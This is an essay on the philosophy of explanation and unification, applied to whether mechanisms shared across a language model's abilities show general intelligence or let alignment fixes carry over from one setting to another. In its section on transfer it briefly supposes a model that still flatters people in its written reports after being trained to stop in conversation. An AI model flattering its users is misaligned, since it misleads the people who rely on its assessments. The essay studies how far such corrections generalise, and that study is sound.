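# When Shared Mechanisms Are Evidence of General Intelligence and of How Far Alignment Carries Over

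## What it means for many abilities to share a few mechanisms

An AI system that translates French, adds numbers and writes computer programs has three capabilities. A capability is something a system can do reliably, and we identify it by a family of tasks. The mechanism behind a capability is the set of parts whose organised activity produces it. Researchers who look inside AI systems sometimes find a shared mechanism, which is one that several capabilities depend on and that does the same job in each.

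People may draw two inferences from the finding that many abilities share a few mechanisms. The first is that the system is generally intelligent. The second is that a fix made in one area will work in another, which matters to people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with intended values. For example, a developer who has trained a chatbot to stop flattering its users would like to know whether the same model will also be honest when it reviews a business plan. Both inferences are appealing partly because of a respectable idea about explanation, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher put in terms of deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. Both can also be wrong, because "share" and "general" each have several meanings.

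### What sharing can mean

A spreadsheet, a chess program and a photo editor on a home computer do different jobs with the same memory chips. Each program stores different things there, so knowing which chip the chess program occupies doesn't explain how it picks a move. Neural networks can share components in a similar way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. Two tasks that rely on different features can therefore use the same part of the network.

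Suppose next that the spreadsheet and the photo editor call the same sorting routine, one to order figures and the other to order pictures by date. Because the component now does the same job in both, we can predict that any new program that needs sorting can use it, and that repairing a fault in it will repair both existing programs. The repair won't help a chess program that never calls the routine.

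Every program also needs the power supply, and all of them stop when someone pulls it out. It does the same job for each program, but delivering current is not part of the method a spreadsheet uses to add a column. The same unit would run a machine that could only play chess, so finding a power supply in a machine is no evidence of whether the machine is narrow or versatile. A better power supply also would not correct a wrong formula.

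Removing either a shared sorting routine or the power supply makes several programs fail, so a crude experiment cannot tell the two apart. Li and Subramani make this criticism of earlier studies of language models, which took common parts as a sign that tasks share an algorithm without checking whether every task needs those parts. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter can find out what the part computes or test whether removing it also breaks unrelated tasks. The experimenter can also alter the part instead of removing it and check whether the answers change in the same way across tasks.

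### The parts of a language model

Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The model turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) of the text into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers along the *residual stream*, a channel that all the layers share. Each part of the model takes its input from the stream, performs a computation and adds the result back, so it can affect any later part.

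Two kinds of parts do the computing. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text, such as from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model has to repeat it. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) block* works on one position at a time and transforms what the stream holds there. Each MLP block contains thousands of *neurons*, units that each output a single number. The small models that Li and Subramani studied each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Whether two tasks "use the same parts" can depend on which unit is counted, because two tasks can use the same block but different neurons inside it.

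A *circuit* is a small set of components that researchers have found to be causally important for a task. A *direction* is a pattern of activity inside the model rather than a component. It is treated as a vector and is associated with some property of the output, such as whether the model refuses a request.

*Ablation* means switching off a component, often by setting its output to zero, or removing a direction from the model's activity, to see what changes. *Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the numerical weights that govern how its parts affect one another. Many alignment interventions are fine-tuning. Others change the model's internals directly, for example by adding or removing a direction.

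### Four conclusions that need different premises

*Breadth* is good performance on many tested tasks. It is the easiest of the four to establish, because testing is enough to show it, and it doesn't require shared mechanisms. For example, a thousand unrelated programs on one disk have breadth. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A claim that a system is general may therefore rest on how many tasks it does well, on how its abilities correlate, or on a guess about tasks nobody has tried.

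That guess concerns *reach*, meaning good performance on tasks that differ from the tested ones. A shared mechanism could help here, because testing has not covered those tasks. But the untested tasks must need what the mechanism does, the mechanism must still work on unfamiliar material, and whatever else the tasks require must also be present. People tend to forget the last condition. For example, a sorting routine shared by fifty programs is not enough to run a fifty-first that also needs speech recognition if the machine has none.

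The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by *learning ability*, which is how quickly a system acquires new skills from little experience. But a system can be skilled without being able to learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people call a child intelligent for its capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. He then imagines an expert whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. The expert could still solve hard problems brilliantly, and everyone would still call that intelligence. Developers routinely build AI systems that have skills but don't learn, since a released version can be fixed software. Drexler also argues that even a fully general learning algorithm would make any particular competence possible without guaranteeing it, because time, information and computing resources are limited.

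A mechanism shared by the skills a model already has is weak evidence about how the model learns. The inference works only if the mechanism also takes part in acquiring new skills. For example, a model might use the same routine to add numbers in recipes, invoices and timetables, and still need an enormous number of examples to learn a new kind of arithmetic.

The last conclusion is *transfer of alignment interventions*, the expectation that a correction made in one setting will hold in others. It has the most demanding premises. The unwanted behaviour must run through the same mechanism in both settings, and the intervention must have changed that mechanism. Fine-tuning might instead have added a narrow exception that applies only to inputs like the training examples. There must also be no other mechanism that produces the behaviour in the new setting. For example, a model could stop flattering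 people in conversation because of a change to how it handles conversation, and still write reports as it did before.

The mechanisms that researchers find shared between abilities mostly carry out tasks, such as retrieving a name from earlier in a text, whereas alignment concerns what a system does with its abilities. Two tasks may use the same mechanism to retrieve facts while separate mechanisms control whether the model reports those facts honestly. The shared mechanism then gives no reason to expect honesty on one task to carry over to the other. Conversely, a system with few abilities and little reach might have one mechanism that determines whether it complies with a request, and a fix to that mechanism would hold everywhere the system operates.

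### A few deep principles or many pieces

The question of how far intelligence rests on a few common mechanisms predates the experiments on language models. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Their immediate subject was whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. In 2011 Hanson traced their disagreement to a narrower issue, the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. Yudkowsky expected such insights to be few and powerful, while Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated content, the small, separable things that a mind knows and can do.

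Hanson compared a mind to New York City, whose roads and subways may be badly laid out but which no better-planned new city could easily replace, because most of its value lies in what has built up there. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with inputs and outputs that someone can design well or badly. He also argued that the parts of human intelligence come as a package, so seeking human-like performance in a single field such as biological research would be like seeking an economy that can make toasters and nothing else. If doing one hard thing well takes the same parts of intelligence as doing many others, then success at it is good evidence of being able to do the others.

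One of Yudkowsky's reasons was the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for more of the variation in a set of test scores than any other. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which might point to something basic that all the tests draw on. Hanson offered three other explanations. People with different strengths may tend to have children together, so that the strengths are inherited together. Skill at one task may help with another, or the brain may have some overall chemical resource that varies from person to person. More of such a resource would raise every score, but this would not be evidence of a common method of thinking. Yudkowsky did not put much weight on the factor either, and called it "pretty weak evidence" in the live debate. Krakauer adds that language models' scores may rise together because the models learn from overlapping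 collections of internet text.

Hanson's argument from history was stronger. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and working hypertext, aiming to make tools that would help it make better tools. The team did not become radically more productive, and it broke up when its funding fell away. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work. Improving a component by half improves the whole system by 2.5 percent if the component accounts for 5 percent of performance, and by 25 percent if it accounts for half. Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky adds a related formula from computing, Amdahl's law. When a part that takes up a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *n* times faster, the whole runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)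 times as fast. With *f* at 0.05, even an infinitely fast part speeds up the whole by only about 5 percent.

That reply answers Hanson on Engelbart, but it also limits what we can infer from a shared mechanism. A component could do exactly the same job in a hundred abilities and contribute only a twentieth of each. It would be a shared mechanism, but most of what makes the system capable would come from other parts of it.

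Language models partly fit both men's expectations. A fairly compact design and one training procedure yield a great range of abilities, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But the models acquire those abilities from vast amounts of text and computation, and Hanson wrote in 2011 that future machines would owe their breadth mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". In a later interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson still held that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

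The engineer Eric Drexler took the idea of many pieces further by proposing general intelligence without a single mind. In Drexler's picture, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), separate systems perform tasks such as translation, aircraft design or computer security, and other systems coordinate them. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and Drexler treats that ability as one more service, which systems for designing, building and testing AI could supply together. Drexler (2019) summarizes the idea in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, by saying that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

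If Drexler is right that such a collection could do everything people want from a general system, then generality does not require the services to share any mechanism, and broad performance is poor evidence of a common core. Safety in Drexler's scheme comes largely from how the services are arranged, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. Correcting the translator would not improve the aircraft designer unless the two shared a component. Developers have since put translation, programming and medical question-answering into single language models, so separate systems look less natural than they did in 2019. However, one set of weights could still hold many separate routines.

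## When explaining many things by few amounts to understanding them

Newton's laws of motion apply to both falling apples and orbiting planets, and people who learn this usually feel that they understand both better. Philosophers of science have tried to explain why. Their answers matter for AI because a researcher who traces many of a model's abilities to a few of its parts seems to have made the same kind of advance.

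Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what about an explanation makes the world easier to understand. A falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without telling us why storms happen, so an explanation must do more than show that we should have expected the event, which was one common answer. Physicists often explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones, such as the reflection of light by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, and most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding how they work. Both points count against another answer, that explanations relate unfamiliar things to familiar ones.

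Friedman's own answer starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From those laws physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If they could derive nothing else, Friedman argued, they would only have swapped one unexplained fact for another. But they can also derive Graham's law, which concerns how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm different gases. Three facts that physicists once had to accept separately now follow from one. The same laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Friedman held that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. He thought the remaining facts could be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, because the reduction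 improves our picture of the world as a whole.

### The trouble with counting facts

Someone could join the Boyle-Charles law and Graham's law with "and" and claim to have reduced two laws to one. We can't rule this out by saying that the joined sentence is really two laws, because every sentence is logically equivalent to a set of several. For example, the laws of mechanics (M) entail the Boyle-Charles law (B), so M is equivalent to the pair "B" and "if B, then M".

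Friedman therefore counted only sentences that are *independently acceptable*. Roughly, one sentence is acceptable independently of another if some grounds are sufficient for accepting the first but not the second. Experiments on gases can establish B without establishing M. But our only reason to accept "if B, then M" may be that we already accept M. If so, the pair doesn't show that M is two laws. A law is atomic, in Friedman's sense, if nobody can split it into two sentences that are each acceptable independently of it.

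Roche and Sober show in *Explanation = unification?* that Friedman's definition reduces to four conditions. A law X explains a law Y if X entails Y, Y is acceptable independently of X, X is atomic, and X has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of X and of each other. The laws of mechanics are supposed to meet all four. The two gas laws joined by "and" fail because they are not atomic.

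Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that joined laws sometimes do explain things. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas expands when no heat enters or leaves it. Each law has its own evidence, so the two together are not atomic, and Friedman's definition wrongly implies that they explain nothing. Roche and Sober accept the objection but think a small repair meets it. They require the derivation to depend on every non-logical term in X, so that the conclusion would no longer follow if we replaced that term with another. Two joined gas laws still don't explain either one, because the derivation doesn't need the other. The derivation of how the gas expands needs both laws, so it still counts as an explanation.

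Roche and Sober's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose a law L₃ entails two others, L₁ and L₂. One scientist has separate evidence for each of the three. Another has evidence only for L₃ and accepts L₁ and L₂ because they follow from it. On Friedman's definition, L₃ explains L₁ for the first scientist but not for the second. By the same definition, a laboratory that had tested a model's translation and spelling separately could explain both by a shared mechanism. A laboratory that found the mechanism first and predicted both abilities from it could not, even though it understands the model at least as well.

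Friedman wanted explanation to be objective, so this result is awkward. Roche and Sober tried counting any evidence someone could have, instead of the evidence people do have. Then "all ravens are black" splits into a law about European ravens and a law about all other ravens, because there could be evidence for either one alone. Every general law splits in a similar way, so none is atomic and none explains anything. Roche and Sober allow that another definition of independent acceptability might work.

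### Kitcher's patterns of argument

Kitcher's alternative was to count patterns of argument instead of facts. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), he builds the idea of a pattern from a sentence such as "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia". (An allele is a variant of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for it if it inherited that variant from both parents.) Replacing some of the non-logical words with letters gives a *schematic sentence*, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter, in this case the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P.

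A sequence of schematic sentences is a schematic argument. Its *classification* specifies which sentences are premises, which sentences follow from which others, and by what rules. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification. Kitcher's reconstruction of Mendel's genetics, slightly reworded here, is a complete example:

1. A gene has two alleles, *A* and *a*, and *A* is dominant.
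2. Individuals with *AA* or *Aa* have trait *P*, and individuals with *aa* have trait *P′*.
3. The individuals in the family tree have the allele pairs *G*₁, *G*₂, and so on up to *G*ₙ.
4. A parent passes each of its two alleles to any one of its offspring with probability ½.
5. For each cross in the family tree, the expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring is *D*.
6. For each cross, the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is *E*.

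The filling instructions are to replace *A* and *a* with names of alleles, *P* and *P′* with names of traits, each *G* with a pair of alleles, and *D* and *E* with definite frequencies. In the classification, the first four sentences are premises, and anyone using the pattern must also show that 2 and 3 agree with the traits observed in the family. Sentence 5 follows from 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and 6 follows from 5 and 2.

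For example, let *A* be the allele for round peas and *a* the allele for wrinkled ones, and cross two *Aa* plants. Each parent passes on *a* half the time, so we expect a quarter of the offspring to be *aa* and wrinkled, and the other three quarters to be round. The same six steps apply to other traits in other species, as long as one gene with two alleles controls the trait and one allele is fully dominant. The pattern also rules out round offspring from two wrinkled parents.

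Kitcher calls a pattern more *stringent* when its conditions are harder to satisfy. If the filling instructions and the classification allow anything, every argument fits the pattern, so sharing it means nothing. At the other extreme, a pattern can be so strict that only one argument fits it.

The last step is to choose among sets of patterns. Kitcher starts with all the statements that scientists accept at a given time and considers different ways of deriving some of them from others. Nobody may use a pattern selectively, so anyone who uses one to explain the orbit of Mars must also accept the matching derivation for Venus. A set of patterns is better if it yields more conclusions, if its patterns are more stringent and if it has fewer of them. A derivation explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern in the best set.

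Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh one virtue against another. The formal rule in the 1989 essay ranks one set above another only when it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Kitcher hopes that when rivals have different strengths, somebody can find a third set that combines those strengths, but admits not knowing whether this is true.

### Sentences that explain themselves

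The single pattern "α, therefore α" derives every accepted statement from itself, but Kitcher can dismiss it because it isn't stringent at all. In a 1981 paper, he raised a more careful version that is harder to dismiss, and Gijsbers (2011) works through it in *Explanation and determination*. We list all the conclusions that Mendel's pattern yields, then write a new "α, therefore α" pattern whose filling instructions allow only sentences from that list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions as Mendel's and is at least as stringent. If we do this for every pattern in science, we get a system that scores as well as the real one, and in which every fact explains itself.

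Kitcher replied that a pattern unifies only spuriously if loosening its filling instructions would let us derive any sentence. Gijsbers shows that this test rejects some good explanations and accepts some bad ones. It rejects the explanation that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. This explanation has the form "α; if α then β; therefore β", and with loose filling instructions β could be any sentence. The test accepts "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because whatever replaces α, the conclusion is still about something being bigger than the moon.

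So Kitcher's 1981 reply fails. In 1989 he also banned artificial predicates, those we wouldn't use to generalise from known cases to new ones. "Is on the list of Mendel's conclusions" looks artificial, so the ban might help. But Kitcher did not apply it to this problem, and Gijsbers considers the 1989 version just as vulnerable.

A simpler remedy is to count premises as well as patterns, as in a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert that Gijsbers describes. An explanation gains credit for each observation that we can derive from something else, and loses credit for each basic hypothesis that we have to add. A hypothesis that accounts for only one observation loses more credit than it gains, and deriving an observation from itself gains none because the conclusion was already among the premises. Circular explanations that explain nothing are easy to produce for AI, such as "the model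 translates because it has a translation ability" and "the model adds because it has an arithmetic ability."

### Towers and their shadows

Given the sun's elevation and the laws of optics, we can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. Only the first derivation explains its conclusion, and a theory of explanation should account for this difference.

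Kitcher wanted to avoid the obvious answer, that towers cause shadows, because he held that our beliefs about causes come from our attempts to unify what we know. He observed that we explain the sizes of towers, stars, animals and mountains by a single pattern, which traces how each thing began and what has happened to it since. If we add a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows, we have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we replace the first pattern with the second, we lose conclusions about objects in the dark, because they cast no shadows.

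A defender of the shadow pattern could answer that an object in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow, since it would cast one if someone lit it. Kitcher applies this idea to harder cases. A pane of glass would cast a shadow if someone painted it, the gut of an embryo would if someone unrolled it and shone a light on it, and DNA would if someone coated it and exposed it to a beam of radiation. To cover everything, the defender would have to join all these dispositions with "or" and call the result a single property, which Kitcher's ban on artificial predicates rules out.

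This deals with shadows, but not with other derivations that run backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents an objection from the philosopher Eric Barnes about the solar system. The laws of mechanics let us derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both kinds of derivation use the same laws and the same sort of information, and there are equally many of each, so neither unifies more. Yet we think that the present explains the future. Replying that fundamental physics treats the two directions alike would give up the ordinary judgments about causes that Kitcher set out to recover. Gijsbers makes a similar point about the tower by imagining a pattern that starts from a thing's final state and works back through its history.

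The same gap appears inside AI models. Suppose a direction is active exactly when a model refuses a request. We can derive the refusal from the activity, or the activity from the refusal, equally simply. An experimenter has to ablate the direction to find out whether its activity produces the refusal.

### Unification without explanation, and the reverse

Gijsbers concludes that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. To show that it isn't sufficient, he imagines a vanished town known only from a list of its inhabitants, which records their clubs and whether each was bald. Every member of the local Rotary club was bald. If the club was large, this generalisation lets us derive many facts from one short pattern, so it unifies what we know about the town. But belonging to the club doesn't explain why any member was bald.

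Gijsbers argues that an explanation doesn't have to unify, and gives the example of Max Planck, who explained the radiation of hot bodies by supposing that light comes in discrete amounts. This conflicted with the wave theory of light and broke many of the connections that physicists had built on it. Planck's idea explained the radiation even though it made physics less unified. Roche and Sober point out that a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, but the right explanation cites a separate cause for each. Two abilities of a language model could likewise have separate circuits, in which case an explanation that derives both from one source would be simpler but wrong.

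These examples seem decisive against the claim that explaining and unifying are the same thing, but unification still has two other uses. First, it can be a reason for belief. Gijsbers thinks we favour unifying explanations because we find their premises easier to believe, and Roche and Sober agree that unifying hypotheses are often better supported, an idea that the philosopher Wayne Myrvold has analysed in terms of probability. Second, Weber and Lefevere (2017), in *Unification, the answer to resemblance questions*, argue that scientists sometimes ask why different things are alike, and that they cannot answer properly without unification. When the question is why two regularities are alike, Weber and Lefevere think the answer requires what they call mechanism unification. For example, someone may want to know why a model makes the same kind of mistake in French as in German. Two complete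 but separate accounts of the mistakes would not explain why they are alike.

Two processes can share a mathematical description without sharing a mechanism. The same equation describes cooling coffee and radioactive decay, although the physical processes are different. Bayesian models describe the mind as combining prior expectations with new evidence according to the rules of probability, and researchers have applied them successfully to perception, movement and reasoning. In *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation* (2017), Matteo Colombo and Stephan Hartmann argue that this success does not necessarily reveal anything about the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. They add that a common framework can still help researchers find those mechanisms, because it constrains what they could be.

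Marcin Miłkowski's *Unification Strategies in Cognitive Science* (2016) distinguishes between integrating theories and unifying them. Researchers can integrate theories by combining them into one body of knowledge, even if its parts are only loosely related. Unification requires more, such as the single set of mechanisms that Allen Newell wanted for all of cognition. A complete wiring diagram of a language model could integrate a hundred separate accounts of its abilities without unifying them. Miłkowski also warns that researchers can push for unification too early, while their field still has several conflicting models.

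### Two explanations of what a model can do

People often explain a language model's abilities by saying that its developers trained it to predict text. As an argument pattern, this might read: "Doing X helps to predict text; training made the model good at predicting text; therefore the model can do X." The filling instructions let X be any ability that could help, and because people write about chess, law, chemistry and grief, almost any ability qualifies. If the model is bad at X, someone can say that the training text contained too few examples of X. The pattern has very little stringency because it fits both success and failure.

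Suppose instead that researchers trace a mechanism and find that a model continues repeated phrases using certain attention heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The pattern is now: "Token *t* occurred earlier, followed by *u*; the heads copy what followed; therefore after the new *t* the model predicts *u*." Only tokens in the text may replace *t* and *u*. This explanation rules out a good deal, because it makes predictions that could turn out false. If it is right, the heads should work on nonsense words as well as on names, they should not help with a phrase that has not occurred before, and ablating them should damage the continuation of every kind of repeated phrase.

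Kitcher's formal rule does not rank the two explanations. The appeal to training yields far more conclusions from a single pattern, but the account of the heads is more stringent, so neither is at least as good as the other on every count. Friedman's idea of independent grounds is more useful here, despite the trouble with his exact definition. To explain an ability X by appeal to training, we need the premise that doing X helps to predict text enough for training to produce it. Often our only reason to believe this is that we have already seen the model do X. In that case each new ability requires a new assumption, and the number of facts we have to accept does not go down.

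A more specific appeal to training would be a better explanation. If researchers knew how many times a fact must appear in the training text before a model learns it, they could count each fact's appearances and predict which facts the model does not know. The two kinds of explanation can also both be correct. Training can explain why a model has its copying heads, and the heads can explain how it finishes a phrase. James Woodward has criticised Kitcher's theory for allowing each fact only one explanation, and Roche and Sober think the criticism is a good one.

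How strict an explanation is matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If an explanation would fit any ability, it gives no reason to expect one untested ability rather than another. The copying heads give a reason to expect a model to succeed with repeated phrases in an invented language, but no reason to expect it to succeed with equations. A developer can also use them to predict which tasks a correction to those heads should affect.

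*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes that researchers who study the insides of neural networks judge their explanations by standards of this kind. Its framework draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science and treats unification as one virtue among others. Another virtue, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, meaning that we cannot change an explanation's details and still account for the same facts. The explanation based on copying heads is hard to vary, because if the heads copied the token before the match instead of the one after it, the model would continue the phrase wrongly. The appeal to predicting text is easy to vary, since we can replace chess with chemistry without changing anything else.

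## When a common source makes a claim more probable

An explanation can be strict and economical but still false, so a researcher who suspects that one mechanism produces four of a model's abilities has to ask how strongly the evidence supports one mechanism over four separate ones. Wayne Myrvold has developed a way to measure this support, which he introduces in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) with two records of coin tosses.

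### Two identical records

Two records each list the same ten coin tosses, HHHTTHTHHT. H₁ is the hypothesis that someone tossed one fair coin ten times and wrote the results down twice. H₂ is the hypothesis that there were two fair coins, each tossed ten times, with one record for each. On either hypothesis, the probability that a given record lists this sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so neither record alone favours H₁ or H₂. But the second record must match the first if H₁ is true, and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it if H₂ is true, so the two records together favour H₁ by a factor of 1,024.

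Myrvold's analysis is Bayesian, so we start with a *prior* for each hypothesis, the probability we give it before seeing the evidence. To compare two hypotheses after seeing it, we multiply the ratio of their priors by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Here the evidence is about a thousand times more probable under H₁ than under H₂, so someone who began by thinking H₁ a hundred times less probable than H₂ should end up thinking it about ten times more probable.

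H₁ unifies the records in two senses. If H₁ is true, anyone who has read one record can predict the other, which would be impossible if the records came from two coins. Myrvold calls this *mutual-information unification*. Under H₁, both records also have a single source, which is *common-origin unification*.

Under a third hypothesis, H₃, there were two fair coins and their results happened to be the same. If H₃ is true, we can again predict one record from the other, although they have no common source, so H₃ gains the same factor of 1,024 over H₂. But H₃ adds to H₂ a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its prior is 1,024 times lower. The two factors cancel, and H₃ ends up exactly as probable as H₂. It should, because once we know that the records match, H₃ is true if and only if H₂ is.

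### Support from findings taken together

Let e₁ and e₂ be two findings, and let b be our background knowledge. P(e₁ | b) is the probability of e₁ given b. The mutual information between the findings is

I(e₁, e₂ | b) = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂ | b) / (P(e₁ | b) × P(e₂ | b)) ]

The numerator is the probability that both findings hold, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is 1, so I is 0. I is positive if learning one finding makes the other more probable, and negative if it makes the other less probable. The logarithm has base 2, so I is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the fraction. With more than two findings, the numerator is the probability that all of them hold, and the denominator is the product of their separate probabilities.

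A hypothesis h unifies the findings, in the mutual-information sense, if they are more informative about each other once we assume h. Write U(h) for the amount:

U(h) = I(e₁, e₂ | h and b) − I(e₁, e₂ | b)

Finally, let R(h, e) be the support that evidence e gives to h. It is log₂ [ P(h | e and b) / P(h | b) ], the number of times that e doubles the probability of h. Myrvold shows that the rules of probability then imply

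R(h, e₁ and e₂) = R(h, e₁) + R(h, e₂) + U(h)

The total support is the support from each finding on its own plus a unification term. When we compare two hypotheses, I(e₁, e₂ | b) is the same for both and cancels. In the coin example, each record on its own supports H₁ and H₂ equally. The mutual information between the records is 10 bits given H₁ and 0 given H₂, so together the records favor H₁ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

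No term in this sum refers to a common origin. Myrvold concludes that a common origin adds to the support for a hypothesis only to the extent that it makes the findings informative about each other. The more unifying of two hypotheses need not gain more support overall, since the other may gain more from the individual findings.

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold applied the same measure to the planets. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to go backwards for a while. In Copernicus's system, this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars. The Earth completes one orbit a year and Mars completes 1/1.88 of an orbit, so the Earth overtakes it every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. Either period can therefore be calculated from the other. In a basic Earth-centred system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels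 round a larger one, and the speeds of these two motions are independent.

Ptolemy's full system did connect them, by a rule that tied each planet's motion to the sun's. This rule corresponds to the coincidence in H₃, because nobody would have expected it from the basic system alone. Ptolemy still had a reason to reject a moving Earth, since he thought it would leave clouds and thrown objects behind. If a hypothesis has a low enough prior, evidence can make it much more probable and still leave it less probable than its rival.

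### Four passes and a fifth task

Suppose a language model passes four tests: adding up a restaurant bill, scaling a recipe, planning a journey from a timetable and checking an invoice. Hypothesis S is that one mechanism serves all four tasks, with a prior probability of 0.5 that it works. Hypothesis D is that the model passes each task independently with probability 0.5.

If S is true, the model passes everything or nothing, so the probability of four passes is 0.5. If D is true, the passes are independent, so the probability is 0.5⁴, or 1/16. The four passes therefore favour S by 8 to 1. A single pass on its own favours neither hypothesis, because its probability is 0.5 on both. The mutual information among the passes is log₂(0.5/0.5⁴) = 3 bits given S and 0 given D. Those 3 bits equal the factor of 8, so all the support comes from the unification term. S gains this much because it rules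 out every mixture of passes and failures, rather like a stringent pattern in Kitcher's sense.

If S and D had equal priors, S now has probability 8/9 and D has probability 1/9. Suppose we know that a fifth task would use the shared mechanism if there is one. If S is true, the model will certainly pass, since the first four passes show that the mechanism works. The overall probability of a pass is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0.5, or about 0.94.

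Usually we don't know what a new task requires. Suppose there is only a 20 percent chance that the fifth task uses the mechanism, and the model otherwise passes half the time. Given S, the probability of a pass is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the overall probability falls to 8/9 × 0.6 + 1/9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. That is only slightly higher than the 0.5 we would have guessed without any tests. More passes of the same kind would add little. Ten would favour S by 512 to 1 but raise the overall probability only to 0.60.

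So how far alignment carries over depends on whether new tasks use the mechanism, and the four passes are no evidence about that. A researcher could work out what the mechanism computes and compare it with what the new task requires. They could also randomly sample the kind of tasks the model will be given in use and check how many depend on the mechanism. If 80 percent do, the probability that the model passes the next one rises to about 0.86.

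The example also assumes that D is the only rival to S. If the model instead has four separate mechanisms, each of which works with probability 0.95, it passes all four tests with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 on S. Passing many tests can therefore be better evidence for many reliable mechanisms than for a single common one. Failures are more useful for distinguishing these hypotheses. Suppose researchers train the model twice, and it passes all four tests after the first run and fails all four after the second. If each run is a fresh chance for the mechanisms to work, the probability of this pattern is 0.25 on S and about 5 in a million on the hypothesis of four reliable mechanisms. Even this pattern would not prove that a single mechanism exists, because the tasks could draw on overlapping sets of many small parts, as in the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's model of test scores.

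The share of the support that we credit to unification depends partly on how we state the hypothesis. If we change S to "one mechanism serves all four tasks, and it works", every pass is certain under the new hypothesis, so one pass no longer makes another more probable. Each pass now favours the new hypothesis over D by 2 to 1, the four together favour it by 16 to 1, and the unification term is zero. But the new hypothesis has only half the prior of S, so it ends up 8 times as probable as D, just as S did. Myrvold makes a similar point about the full systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus, which had every number filled in and so entailed the observations. To see what unification contributes, we have to compare the versions that left the numbers open.

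### One disease or two

In 2004 the philosopher Marc Lange replied to Myrvold's earlier paper with two kinds of counterexample. One concerns Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in discrete quanta, which connected several phenomena that had seemed unrelated. Lange compared it with the hypothesis that light is not quantized but behaves, by coincidence, exactly as if it were. The phenomena are equally informative about one another under both hypotheses, but Lange held that they support Einstein's more because it explains them.

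Myrvold replies that "support" could mean either how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence or how much the evidence raises its probability. Einstein's hypothesis does better in the first sense, because the coincidence was so improbable to begin with, but the two hypotheses do equally well in the second. This seems right to me arithmetically, since the coincidence about light has the same structure as H₃.

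*Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) develops Lange's other example, which is medical. A patient, Jones, has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both, but Jones could instead have flu, which can cause the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which can cause the rash. Lupus would be a common origin, but once we assume that Jones has it, neither symptom is further evidence of the other. The unification term is therefore the same for both diagnoses, although most people would think lupus is the better one.

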